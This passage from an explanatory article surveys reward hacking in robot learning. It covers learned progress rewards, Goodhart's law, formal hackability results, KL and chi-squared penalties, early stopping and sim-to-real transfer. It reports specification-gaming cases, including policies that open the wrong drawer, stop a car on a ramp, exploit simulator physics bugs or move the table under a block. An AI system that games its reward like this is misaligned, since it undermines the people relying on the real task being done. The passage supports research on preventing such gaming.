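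Another remedy is to withhold the reward when the judgement is uncertain. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single successful demonstration of the task. A program cuts the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and compares the robot's latest movements with each clip. The best match shows how far the robot has got. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if this match is close enough to be trusted and comes later in the demonstration than any earlier trusted match. Otherwise it receives nothing. A robot that keeps holding a towel in a promising position therefore earns nothing more after the first reward, whereas the Lego arm could keep collecting its grasping reward by holding on to its brick.

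Yang and colleagues compared this with Robometer and with a reward given only for success, again using π0 and DSRL. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 episodes of practice.

| Task | Before practice | Success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
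| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, the robot would have done better without Robometer's progress scores. RARM had the advantage of a demonstration of each task, while Robometer had only the written instruction.

To see what the confidence test contributed, the researchers compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the test, and almost twice as much without it. This is a single pair of videos, but the robot also did worse without the test in simulated training.

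RARM has trouble with repetitive tasks such as stirring a pot, because the first turn looks the same as the tenth. A robot that finds a very different way of doing the job may also get little reward, since its movements won't match the demonstration.

### Scoring by stages

Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress when a task can take one minute or three. Flattening a T-shirt may take one person a few seconds and another most of the video, so the same flat shirt can be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had people mark where each stage begins and ends, then gave each stage a fixed share of the progress scale based on its average share of the time. If flattening takes 40 percent of the time on average, a freshly flattened shirt is always labeled 0.4. The model first identifies the stage and then estimates how far the robot has got within it.

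In a test on 36 attempts by a real robot, SARM correctly sorted 35 into successes, partial successes and failures, while ReWiND sorted 27 correctly. Chen and colleagues then used SARM's scores to choose which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a policy should copy most closely. A robot using this policy folded a flat T-shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With ReWiND's scores instead, it succeeded in 6 and 3 trials respectively, and with ordinary imitation of all the demonstrations, in 1 and 0. The policy trained with SARM's scores learned by weighted imitation, not by practice, so it had no opportunity to exploit mistakes in those scores.

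### Turning progress into reward

A robot can learn the wrong behavior even from accurate progress scores if engineers convert them into rewards carelessly. If they reward each increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and count later rewards for less, the robot gets a small continuing benefit for staying in any situation with a high score. A robot with a plug resting at the edge of its socket may then earn more reward by keeping it there than by trying to insert it and risking a drop.

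Robo-Dopamine uses the potential-based reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which removes the incentive to settle for positions that are nearly good enough. When Tan and colleagues went back to the simpler form, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0 to 41.3 percent because the robot settled for such positions.

The theorem behind this form guarantees only that the best strategy is still the one that earns the most reward for finishing. In Robo-Dopamine, the model that estimates progress also determines that reward, because the task counts as finished when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model scores a plug held in front of the socket as inserted, the robot will be rewarded for finishing even though the plug isn't in, and using the correct formula won't fix this.

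### More than one camera

A second camera can expose some of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine on 180 attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. It had to classify each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, and it was right for 83.9 percent of them with one view and 92.8 percent with several. When a gripper hid a block from the main camera, the block was often still visible from a camera on the wrist.

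Varying the camera viewpoint during training also helps. In a simulated reaching task with Google's Gemma 3 model as the judge, the gripper learned to line up with the target along the camera's line of sight, much as the hand had done in 2017, but reached it in only 7 percent of episodes. When half of the simulations used a front view and half a side view, success rose to 41 percent.

No camera angle directly shows how hard a gripper is pressing. Yang and colleagues suggest adding depth or touch sensors for tasks that depend on contact. Tian and colleagues doubt that missing senses are the main problem, because people can recognise bad behaviour without feeling the forces involved. Their argument is convincing for spilled nuts or a lid that hits a bowl, but less so for a task like scratching a patient's arm, where the force itself is the danger.

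## Why harder optimisation of an imperfect reward can make the result worse

An invented example shows how practice can make a robot worse at its job. The robot wipes tables, pressing down with a force of f newtons, and earns a reward for the share of the dirt it removes:

reward = 1 − e^(−f/5)

Pressing also scratches the table, which the reward leaves out. If the scratches cost the owner (f/20)², the wiping is worth

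true value = 1 − e^(−f/5) − (f/20)²

| Force | Reward | Cost of scratches | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 4 N | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 8 N | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 12 N | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 16 N | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 20 N | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Up to about 8 newtons, the reward and the true value rise together. At 8 newtons, one more newton removes another 4 percent of the dirt but does enough damage to cancel the benefit. At 16 newtons, one more removes less than 1 percent of the dirt and does about ten times as much harm as good. The reward is still rising, so training keeps increasing the force. An engineer who watched only the reward would see steady progress up to 20 newtons, even though the owner would be better off at that force if the table had been left dirty.

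A "true reward" is a reward function that captures the intended task exactly. To study how harder optimisation can make results worse, researchers usually choose a true reward themselves, train a policy on an imperfect proxy for it, and measure how well the policy scores on both.

### The search for an unhackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

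J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the average return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can make the true result worse. The wiping reward is hackable, because pressing with 20 newtons earns more than pressing with 8 and is worth less.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

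Even the safe version of the proxy can fail when chance affects which rooms a robot cleans. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first robot scores higher under the proxy, with 1 point against an average of 0.9, but it cleans one room, while the second cleans an average of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is true in general. If policies can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return.

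The argument is simplest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin before each episode to choose its policy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. The robot follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the robot's average return rises linearly under either reward. Any other policy π therefore earns the same return as some mixture under the proxy, and the same return as some mixture under the true reward.

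Suppose those mixtures differ, with λ = 0.6 under the proxy and λ = 0.4 under the true reward. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then scores lower than π on the proxy and higher on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, the two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies identically.

A policy without memory can't remember the coin toss, so the result needs a different proof for such policies. That proof uses the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. Good performance on the proxy does not remove the problem, because the result also holds if the robot considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

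With a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies don't all behave identically. Two policies must tie before a gradual change to the true reward can swap their places in the ranking. At the first such tie, the altered reward no longer distinguishes those two policies but has not yet put any pair in the wrong order, so it can serve as the proxy. This is little help to a robot that explores by chance, because its action probabilities can take infinitely many values, which makes its set of policies infinite.

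The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or the robot would never find either policy. A wiping reward that included scratches but undercounted them by 1 percent would be hackable, yet a robot trained on it would still be almost perfect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) criticises the definition on the same grounds, because knowing that a proxy is hackable does not show whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic.

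### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose engineers train 100 wiping policies and keep the one that gets the highest score from a camera-based scoring system with random errors. The winner is probably good, but its score is probably too high. If true quality and the scoring errors vary by the same amount, about half of the winner's lead over the average score is error. Choosing from more policies still produces a better robot on average, but not one as good as its score suggests.

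The ruined table is an example of extremal Goodhart. At 2 newtons, scratch damage is only 0.01, so an engineer who had seen only gentle wiping would have no reason to include it in the reward. Training then pushes the robot into a range where the missing term matters most. The measurement can also break down at extremes. If a force sensor can't register more than 15 newtons, a penalty on measured force stops growing there, however hard the robot presses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between these two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

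In causal Goodhart, the robot changes a measurement without changing what the measurement is supposed to indicate. People often wipe tables with a damp cloth, so the clean tables in their demonstrations may also be shiny. A robot rewarded for shine could wet the dirt without removing it. Similarly, DeepMind's simulated arm was rewarded for raising the bottom face of a brick, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it.

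Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals manipulates the measure. For example, if a company paid its operators for every successful episode, they might start to mark badly wiped tables as successes. The scratched table can happen without anyone manipulating the reward, if the reward doesn't account for scratches and the robot can press hard enough to cause them.

### Larger models, finer actions and longer training

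Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were among the first to test systematically how an agent's abilities affect reward hacking. They used four simulations: self-driving cars in traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river. None of the simulations involved a robot arm. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards and trained neural networks of very different sizes on each.

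| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
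| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, without a sudden shift |

With average speed as the proxy, small networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars can drive at 30 metres per second if the last car stays on the ramp, and all 20 can drive at 27 if it merges. Counting the stopped car's speed as zero, the average is 28.5, so stopping it scores higher on the proxy even though that car never reaches its destination.

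Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. It is hard to predict from smaller networks because they had not yet learned to exploit the flaw in the reward.

In the traffic task, letting the cars choose their acceleration in finer steps also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that underweighted smooth movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered it on that task. Giving the policy better information through more COVID tests also slightly reduced the true reward.

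Most of these proxies looked sensible. They had a strong positive correlation with the true reward across episodes, even where hacking occurred. In one Riverraid task, more ability even helped. The proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score.

Whether a result counts as worse depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task it was the cost of treatment, so the larger networks scored worse by giving more insulin, although they lowered the patient's risk. A later study used the same simulator with roughly the opposite arrangement, in which health was the true reward and the cost of insulin was the proxy.

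### How often the true reward falls

Later work found this decline often, but not always. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small grids, trees and random environments, each with a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. As they optimised harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. They made the proxies by mixing random rewards, so this figure doesn't estimate the risk for a reward that an engineer has written with care.

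Geometry helps explain why optimising a proxy reward harder can reduce the true reward. In a simple example, the true reward is distance north and the proxy is distance north-east. A walker heading north-east at first increases both, then reaches a wall running east-south-east, which represents the limits of what any policy can do. Following the wall east-south-east still increases the proxy slightly but reduces the true reward. The closer the two reward directions are to each other, the fewer wall angles can cause this.

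In language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found the same hill-shaped curve, and a larger reward model or more training data made the drop smaller. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once. The wiping robot's true value does so at 8 newtons. Neither the theorem nor the proxy reward alone shows where this change will happen.

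### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual safeguard is to penalise the robot for departing from a reference policy, often one learned from demonstrations, as Physical Intelligence did with the Ethernet plug.

Suppose the wiping robot first learned from people who press with 4 newtons, which gives a value of 0.51. During practice, it loses c × (f − 4)² of its reward when it presses with f newtons. If c is 0.005, it settles at about 8 newtons, the best force. If c is 0.0005, it presses with nearly 15 newtons and the value falls to 0.41, lower than before practice. If c is 0.05, it stays at about 4.8 newtons and the value reaches only 0.56. To choose c well, the engineers would need to know about the scratches they forgot to include in the reward.

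For policies that act partly at random, the standard penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then aims to maximise

average proxy reward − β × KL(new policy, reference)

and the ideal result has a simple form. The new probability of any attempt τ is proportional to

(its probability under the reference) × e^(r(τ)/β)

where r(τ) is the attempt's reward. High-scoring attempts become more common, and a smaller β strengthens the effect.

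*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain a fault in robots trained with Robometer, the reward model that judges progress from video. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before practice, the simulated robot succeeded in 17 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong drawers 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt earned its group's average, the formula with β = 1 would raise successes to about 23 percent and wrong drawers to about 18 percent. With β = 0.5, they would reach 30 and 23 percent. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because they still score well above the overall average.

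Actual training raised the two rates by 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points. The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in 120 trials for each type of reward.

| Policy on the real arm | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Practised with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Practised with an exact success signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

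These results don't fit a simple pattern of success rising and then falling. Success rose, so an engineer watching for a drop would have missed the problem. Success did fall in another set-up, where stronger optimisation concentrated on the very highest scores, many of which belonged to wrong drawers.

Gentler optimisation only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer errors. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that penalties used to restrain optimisation limit how much reward a policy can gain, whether the gain comes from doing the task better or from exploiting flaws in the reward.

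### What the robot does and where it ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Hacking happens when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy earned. If the reference policy wipes with 4 newtons, then 20 newtons counts as hacking but 12 does not, because 12 newtons earns a true reward of 0.55 and the reference earns 0.51. This standard is looser than that of Skalse and colleagues, and it allows the proxy to be very wrong in situations the reference policy never reaches.

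The definition leads to a guarantee:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's improvement over the reference policy in the proxy or true reward, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the robot reaches the same proxy gain by behaving very differently from the reference policy, with χ² at 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall.

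The penalty therefore applies to both where the robot ends up and what it does there. KL penalties usually compare only actions, and small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference by that measure, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. Chi-squared also penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If a behaviour becomes 100 times as common as under the reference, the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, while chi-squared depends on the 100 itself.

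Calculating visits exactly is impractical, so the method trains another network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference's and uses its output as the penalty. The table shows the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The tomato task is a small grid world in which a robot can make all the plants look watered by standing in a sprinkler.

| Simulation | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
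|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

This protection can limit improvement when the reference policy is poor. In the pandemic task, the chi-squared penalty closed only about 11 percent of the gap between a poor reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with more than 80 percent in traffic and insulin. All these figures are favourable because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which an engineer with only a proxy couldn't have identified.

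Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their bound is a little tighter, at 0.38 instead of 0.33 in the example above. It still requires a value for r and gives no guarantee for situations that the reference policy never visits.

A wiping robot that learned from someone who barely touched the table has the same difficulty as the pandemic policy. If the reference force is 1 newton and the penalty is strong (c = 0.05), the robot settles at about 2.3 newtons and a value of 0.35, little more than half the maximum possible. One remedy is to reset the reference to the current policy from time to time. In experiments on language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that such resets gave a higher true reward than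 training in a single stage with a fixed reference. But each reset also lets the policy move further from the behaviour people originally demonstrated.

### Stopping early

Another option is to end training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop if engineers can put an upper limit on the proxy's error, which they express as an angle θ between the two rewards. Early in training, a small change in behaviour brings a large gain in proxy reward. Later the gains shrink. Their rule is to stop when

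gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward

because beyond that point at least one true reward within the limit would get worse.

Suppose the table's owner knows only that each extra newton does at most 0.1 of damage. By the same reasoning, the robot should stop increasing its force when an extra newton removes less than 10 percent of the dirt, which happens at about 3.5 newtons. The true value there is 0.47, about a quarter below the best possible.

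In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the engineers underestimate the error, the rule may offer no protection.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat its written reward as evidence, assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the places where they test it. The robot can then reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

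P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward, test environment) × P(true reward)

Suppose the engineers tested the wiping robot only on steel worktops that don't scratch. A reward for removing dirt works well there whether or not the engineers care about scratches, so the robot can't tell from the reward whether they do. If it started out treating the two possibilities as equally likely, it still does when it meets a wooden table. Pressing with 20 newtons is then worth 0.98 if scratches don't matter and −0.02 if they do, an average of 0.48. Pressing with 8 newtons averages 0.72, so the robot wipes more gently even though the reward doesn't include scratches.

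However, the method works only if somebody has included scratches among the possible concerns, because it needs a list of candidate true rewards with a starting probability for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the calculation must also be feasible. And a robot that avoids everything uncertain may leave the wooden table dirty. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate reward for each test environment, and the robot combines these rewards into one estimate of the true reward. Including a wooden table in the tests would supply the missing information about scratches.

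### When an imperfect reward works well

Many robots do well with imperfect rewards. Physical Intelligence's robots folded laundry faster and more reliably with a reward that ignored most of what makes a fold neat. Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested caused no decline in performance as networks grew, and about four-fifths of the proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments caused no decline either. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

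The theory predicts this when the robot can't do much harm by scoring higher. If the wiping robot's motor could press with at most 8 newtons, the original reward would be adequate. A reward is also adequate if what it leaves out improves along with what it measures, as the score did in Riverraid. A person who judges the finished job also leaves less room for error than a formula that scores one part of it.

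The size of the largest errors matters too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. In the case they call benign, both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, so selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the goal. When the goal has four times the variance of an independent error, for example, about 80 percent of an extreme score comes from the goal. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, a very high score probably comes mostly from error, and in one of their examples selecting for higher scores drives the goal to its minimum.

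The same distinction affects KL penalties. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge mistakes are fairly common, a policy can get an enormous reward while staying close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it. Suppose a glitch gives a million points, and the robot triggers it once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million. Its average reward rises by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is less than 0.01. The language reward models they tested seemed to have milder errors. A hand-written robot reward that divides by a distance can produce such extreme values, but a reward model that scores between 0 and 1 can't.

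Bounded scores don't prevent ordinary failures. Practice with Robometer, whose scores are bounded, cut the cup-stacking robot's success rate to 5 percent. A reward error can also do harm even when bad behaviour doesn't earn the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling reward for a poor result can keep a policy near that result and slow its improvement, much as DeepMind's arm kept holding its brick.

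Luo and colleagues suggest checking the reward before training. Engineers run the starting policy, label each attempt by hand or from simulator data, and score all the attempts with the proposed reward. If a harmful kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven were made before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the engineers have to know which failures to label, and they wouldn't label scratches if the starting policy wiped too gently to leave any.

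## Practice in simulation

Each training run in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment took 5,040 attempts. At a minute per attempt, a real arm would need 84 hours of continuous work, and somebody would have to shut the drawers each time. Like most people who teach robots by practice, the researchers used a simulator, a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move. Nothing in a simulator breaks, resetting the scene is instant, and the reward function can read the exact position of every object from the computer's memory.

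A simulator can also run many copies of a robot at once. If 4,000 simulated robots practise at normal speed for five hours, they collect 20,000 hours of experience, more than two years' worth. One policy controls all of them and learns from all their attempts.

A simulator can also copy a scene partway through an attempt. In *Z-1* (2026), the Zioneer Robot Team used this to train a vision-language-action model in simulated kitchens. One attempt ran until the gripper was close to the object, then the program copied the whole scene and ran a group of attempts from that point. Any difference in their scores had to come from what the arm did next, which makes it easier to tell which actions improved the score. Average success over 24 tasks rose by 13.2 percentage points to 80.6 percent, though all the tests were also in simulation.

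A simulator only approximates a real robot in a real room. The differences that make a policy do worse on the real robot are called the sim-to-real gap.

### A humanoid learns to walk

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a walking policy for its Figure 02 robot entirely in simulation. Thousands of simulated robots with slightly different physical properties walked at the same time. The simulation included varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. The robot earned points for matching reference movements of a human walk, with heel strikes and swinging arms, and for keeping to the requested speed. The reward also covered power consumption and staying upright when pushed.

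The engineers then loaded the policy onto real robots without further training. Real motors don't produce exactly the force that a simulated motor would, so a separate controller measured the force at the joints about a thousand times a second and corrected it. Ten robots walked with the same network and no individual adjustments. Figure's videos show that the transfer worked, but the company published no count of falls, so how reliably it worked is unknown.

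Walking is well suited to practice in simulation because the policy relies on sensors in the robot's joints rather than cameras, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images.

### Varying what nobody can measure

The variation of physical properties that Figure and DrEureka used is called domain randomisation. For each simulated robot or episode, the program draws new values from ranges set in advance. If ξ stands for one set of values and J(π, ξ) for the average return of policy π under them, training maximises

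the average of J(π, ξ) over all the sets of values the program might draw.

The hope is that the real robot will behave like one more draw.

Suppose an arm holds a brick that weighs 1 newton between two fingers. If the friction coefficient is μ, each finger has to press with at least 1/(2μ) newtons. In a simulator where μ is always 0.6, about 0.83 newtons is enough, and a small penalty on force will teach the arm to press no harder than that. If the real brick has a μ of 0.4, it needs 1.25 newtons, so the arm will drop it. An arm that practised with values from 0.3 to 1.2, and lost enough reward for every dropped brick, would learn to press with 1.67 newtons and hold them all. But it would also press twice as hard as a brick with a μ of 0.6 requires, which could damage a soft object such as a ripe tomato. A policy with some memory can avoid some of this excess force by pressing gently at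 first and tightening its grip if the brick starts to slip.

The method became well known through OpenAI's work on a robot hand with five fingers. In 2018 the company trained a policy to turn a block to requested positions, using about 100 years of simulated experience gathered in 50 hours. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row when the physics had been varied in training, and a median of zero when it had not. In 2019 the same hand manipulated a Rubik's cube, after training in which the ranges of variation widened automatically whenever the policy performed well enough within the current ones. An ordinary program calculated which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers. The hand solved the cube about 60 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time from the hardest scrambles.

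### Matching the simulator to one arm

Wide ranges are not enough for fitting parts together, where a few millimetres matter. Before moving their policies to a real UR7e arm, Yin and colleagues, whose robots practised from starting positions scattered all along the task, made the simulator resemble that arm, a step called system identification. Arms of the same model differ slightly in the lengths of their parts, so the researchers loaded the factory's measurements for theirs. They then swung the real joints back and forth at a wide range of speeds and recorded the movement. A search program adjusted the simulated friction, motor inertia and motor delay until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path.

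The typical error in the joint angles fell from about 7 degrees to less than 2. If a gripper is 80 centimetres from the shoulder, an uncorrected 7-degree error at the shoulder would put it almost 10 centimetres out of place, and a 2-degree error nearly 3 centimetres.

The researchers then varied the physics around the measured values. They changed joint friction by up to 20 percent and the robot's mass by up to 30 percent, and varied the weight of the part in the gripper from 20 to 200 grams. They also varied the camera images, using 920 kinds of lighting and 957 surface textures.

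A more realistic simulation made learning harder at first. With the measured joint friction, the arm explored poorly and training often failed. Yin and colleagues therefore started training without joint friction or motor delay, then added both gradually while the policy kept succeeding. The first stage took from 8 hours for inserting a peg to 24 hours for a drawer, on four graphics processors.

The policy had practised with the exact positions of all the objects, which the real robot didn't have. So the researchers ran the policy for 80,000 episodes in the simulator, rendered the matching camera images, and trained a second network to copy the policy's actions from those images. This second network controlled the real arm.

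| Policy and place of test | Insert a peg | Screw in a table leg | Insert a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulator | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera images, simulator | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Camera images, real arm | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Camera images, real arm, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |

Ordinary imitation of 100 human demonstrations succeeded about 2 percent of the time on each task, although 100 demonstrations are few for such varied starting positions.

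Using cameras, the arm did best with the drawer in the simulator but worst with it in reality, so simulated success did not reliably predict which skill would transfer. The arm gets the drawer in by flipping it over, and Yin and colleagues found that even small control errors spoil the flip. The arm did better with the peg and the leg in reality than in the simulator, perhaps because a single laboratory has less confusing light and fewer odd textures than the simulated scenes. Most of the success with the peg came from picking it up and retrying after the arm dropped it or missed the hole. The arm could learn to do this because its practice had included many awkward starting positions.

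### Physics errors that earn reward

The sim-to-real gap usually only makes a robot perform somewhat worse in the real world. But if an error in the simulated physics raises the score, the robot will practise using that error.

Many of the best-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program generates many simulated bodies or controllers, keeps those with the highest scores and makes altered copies of them. Robots today use different learning rules, but these favour high scores in the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from the researchers who ran the experiments.

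Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving simulated soft robots to move quickly. Their simulator, like most, advanced time in small steps. Between steps, the bottom of a robot could pass into the floor before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the robot back out, which added energy that the robot had not supplied.

Some invented numbers show how much energy this can be. Suppose a foot is 1 millimetre above the floor, moving down at half a metre per second, and the simulator advances in steps of 1/120 of a second. After one step, the foot is about 3.2 millimetres inside the floor. If the simulated floor pushes back like a spring with a stiffness k of 100,000 newtons per metre, the energy released is

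½ × k × depth² = ½ × 100,000 × 0.0032² ≈ 0.5 joules,

enough to lift a 1-kilogram robot 5 centimetres. With steps a tenth as long, the foot could sink by no more than 0.42 millimetres before the program noticed, and the gain would be under a hundredth of a joule.

Cheney's simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Over the generations, the robots shrank to a few cells and vibrated across the ground using energy they gained from the floor. The researchers fixed this by raising the minimum size, damping contact with the ground and changing how the simulator set its time steps.

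Karl Sims had met a similar problem in 1994 with simulated swimmers, some of which twitched small body parts and shot through the water at impossible speeds. His simulator used the Euler method, which assumes that speed stays constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, every step of length h multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second and no friction, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy over that second. A part that swings ten times a second gains about fiftyfold. Twitching was therefore worth far more than any ordinary stroke.

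In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving higher scores to those that put less force on the plane and its pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero.

Current robot training can also produce policies that exploit errors in the simulation. When Yin and colleagues modelled the gripper's linkages as loosely connected parts, the simulated gripper flexed like a spring, and a policy could exploit bending that was impossible in the real one. They had to lock the simulated parts together.

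### What happens to the trick on a real robot

Tricks like these usually stop working on hardware, because a real floor supplies no free energy, but a flaw in the reward remains. Sims also scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, and some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. The physics was correct, so a real tower would fall just as fast and earn the same score. Similarly, DeepMind's arm could have earned its points for grasping by flipping a real brick.

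Smaller errors are harder to notice because the policy still partly works. Some of Yin and colleagues' policies turned the peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in the simulator but needed precise timing that the real gripper couldn't match. The researchers trained several policies from different random starting points, added noise to their actions in the simulator, and kept the one that performed best. They found that this test predicted success on the real arm well.

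Strange behaviour isn't always a sign of a physics error, though. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that a simulated arm was taking five times as long as usual to learn to reach its targets. Its main motor had been left off by mistake. The arm had been swinging the whole robot round by turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which is physically possible.

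### The arm that moved the table

Another often-repeated case is a simulated arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table and moved the table instead. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such behaviour, traces it to a 2018 bug report by a user named Chopra about FetchPush, a standard practice task. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the block counts as having reached the target when it is less than 5 centimetres away. The calculation doesn't include the table, so the arm earns the same reward whether it pushes the block to the target or moves the table to carry it there.

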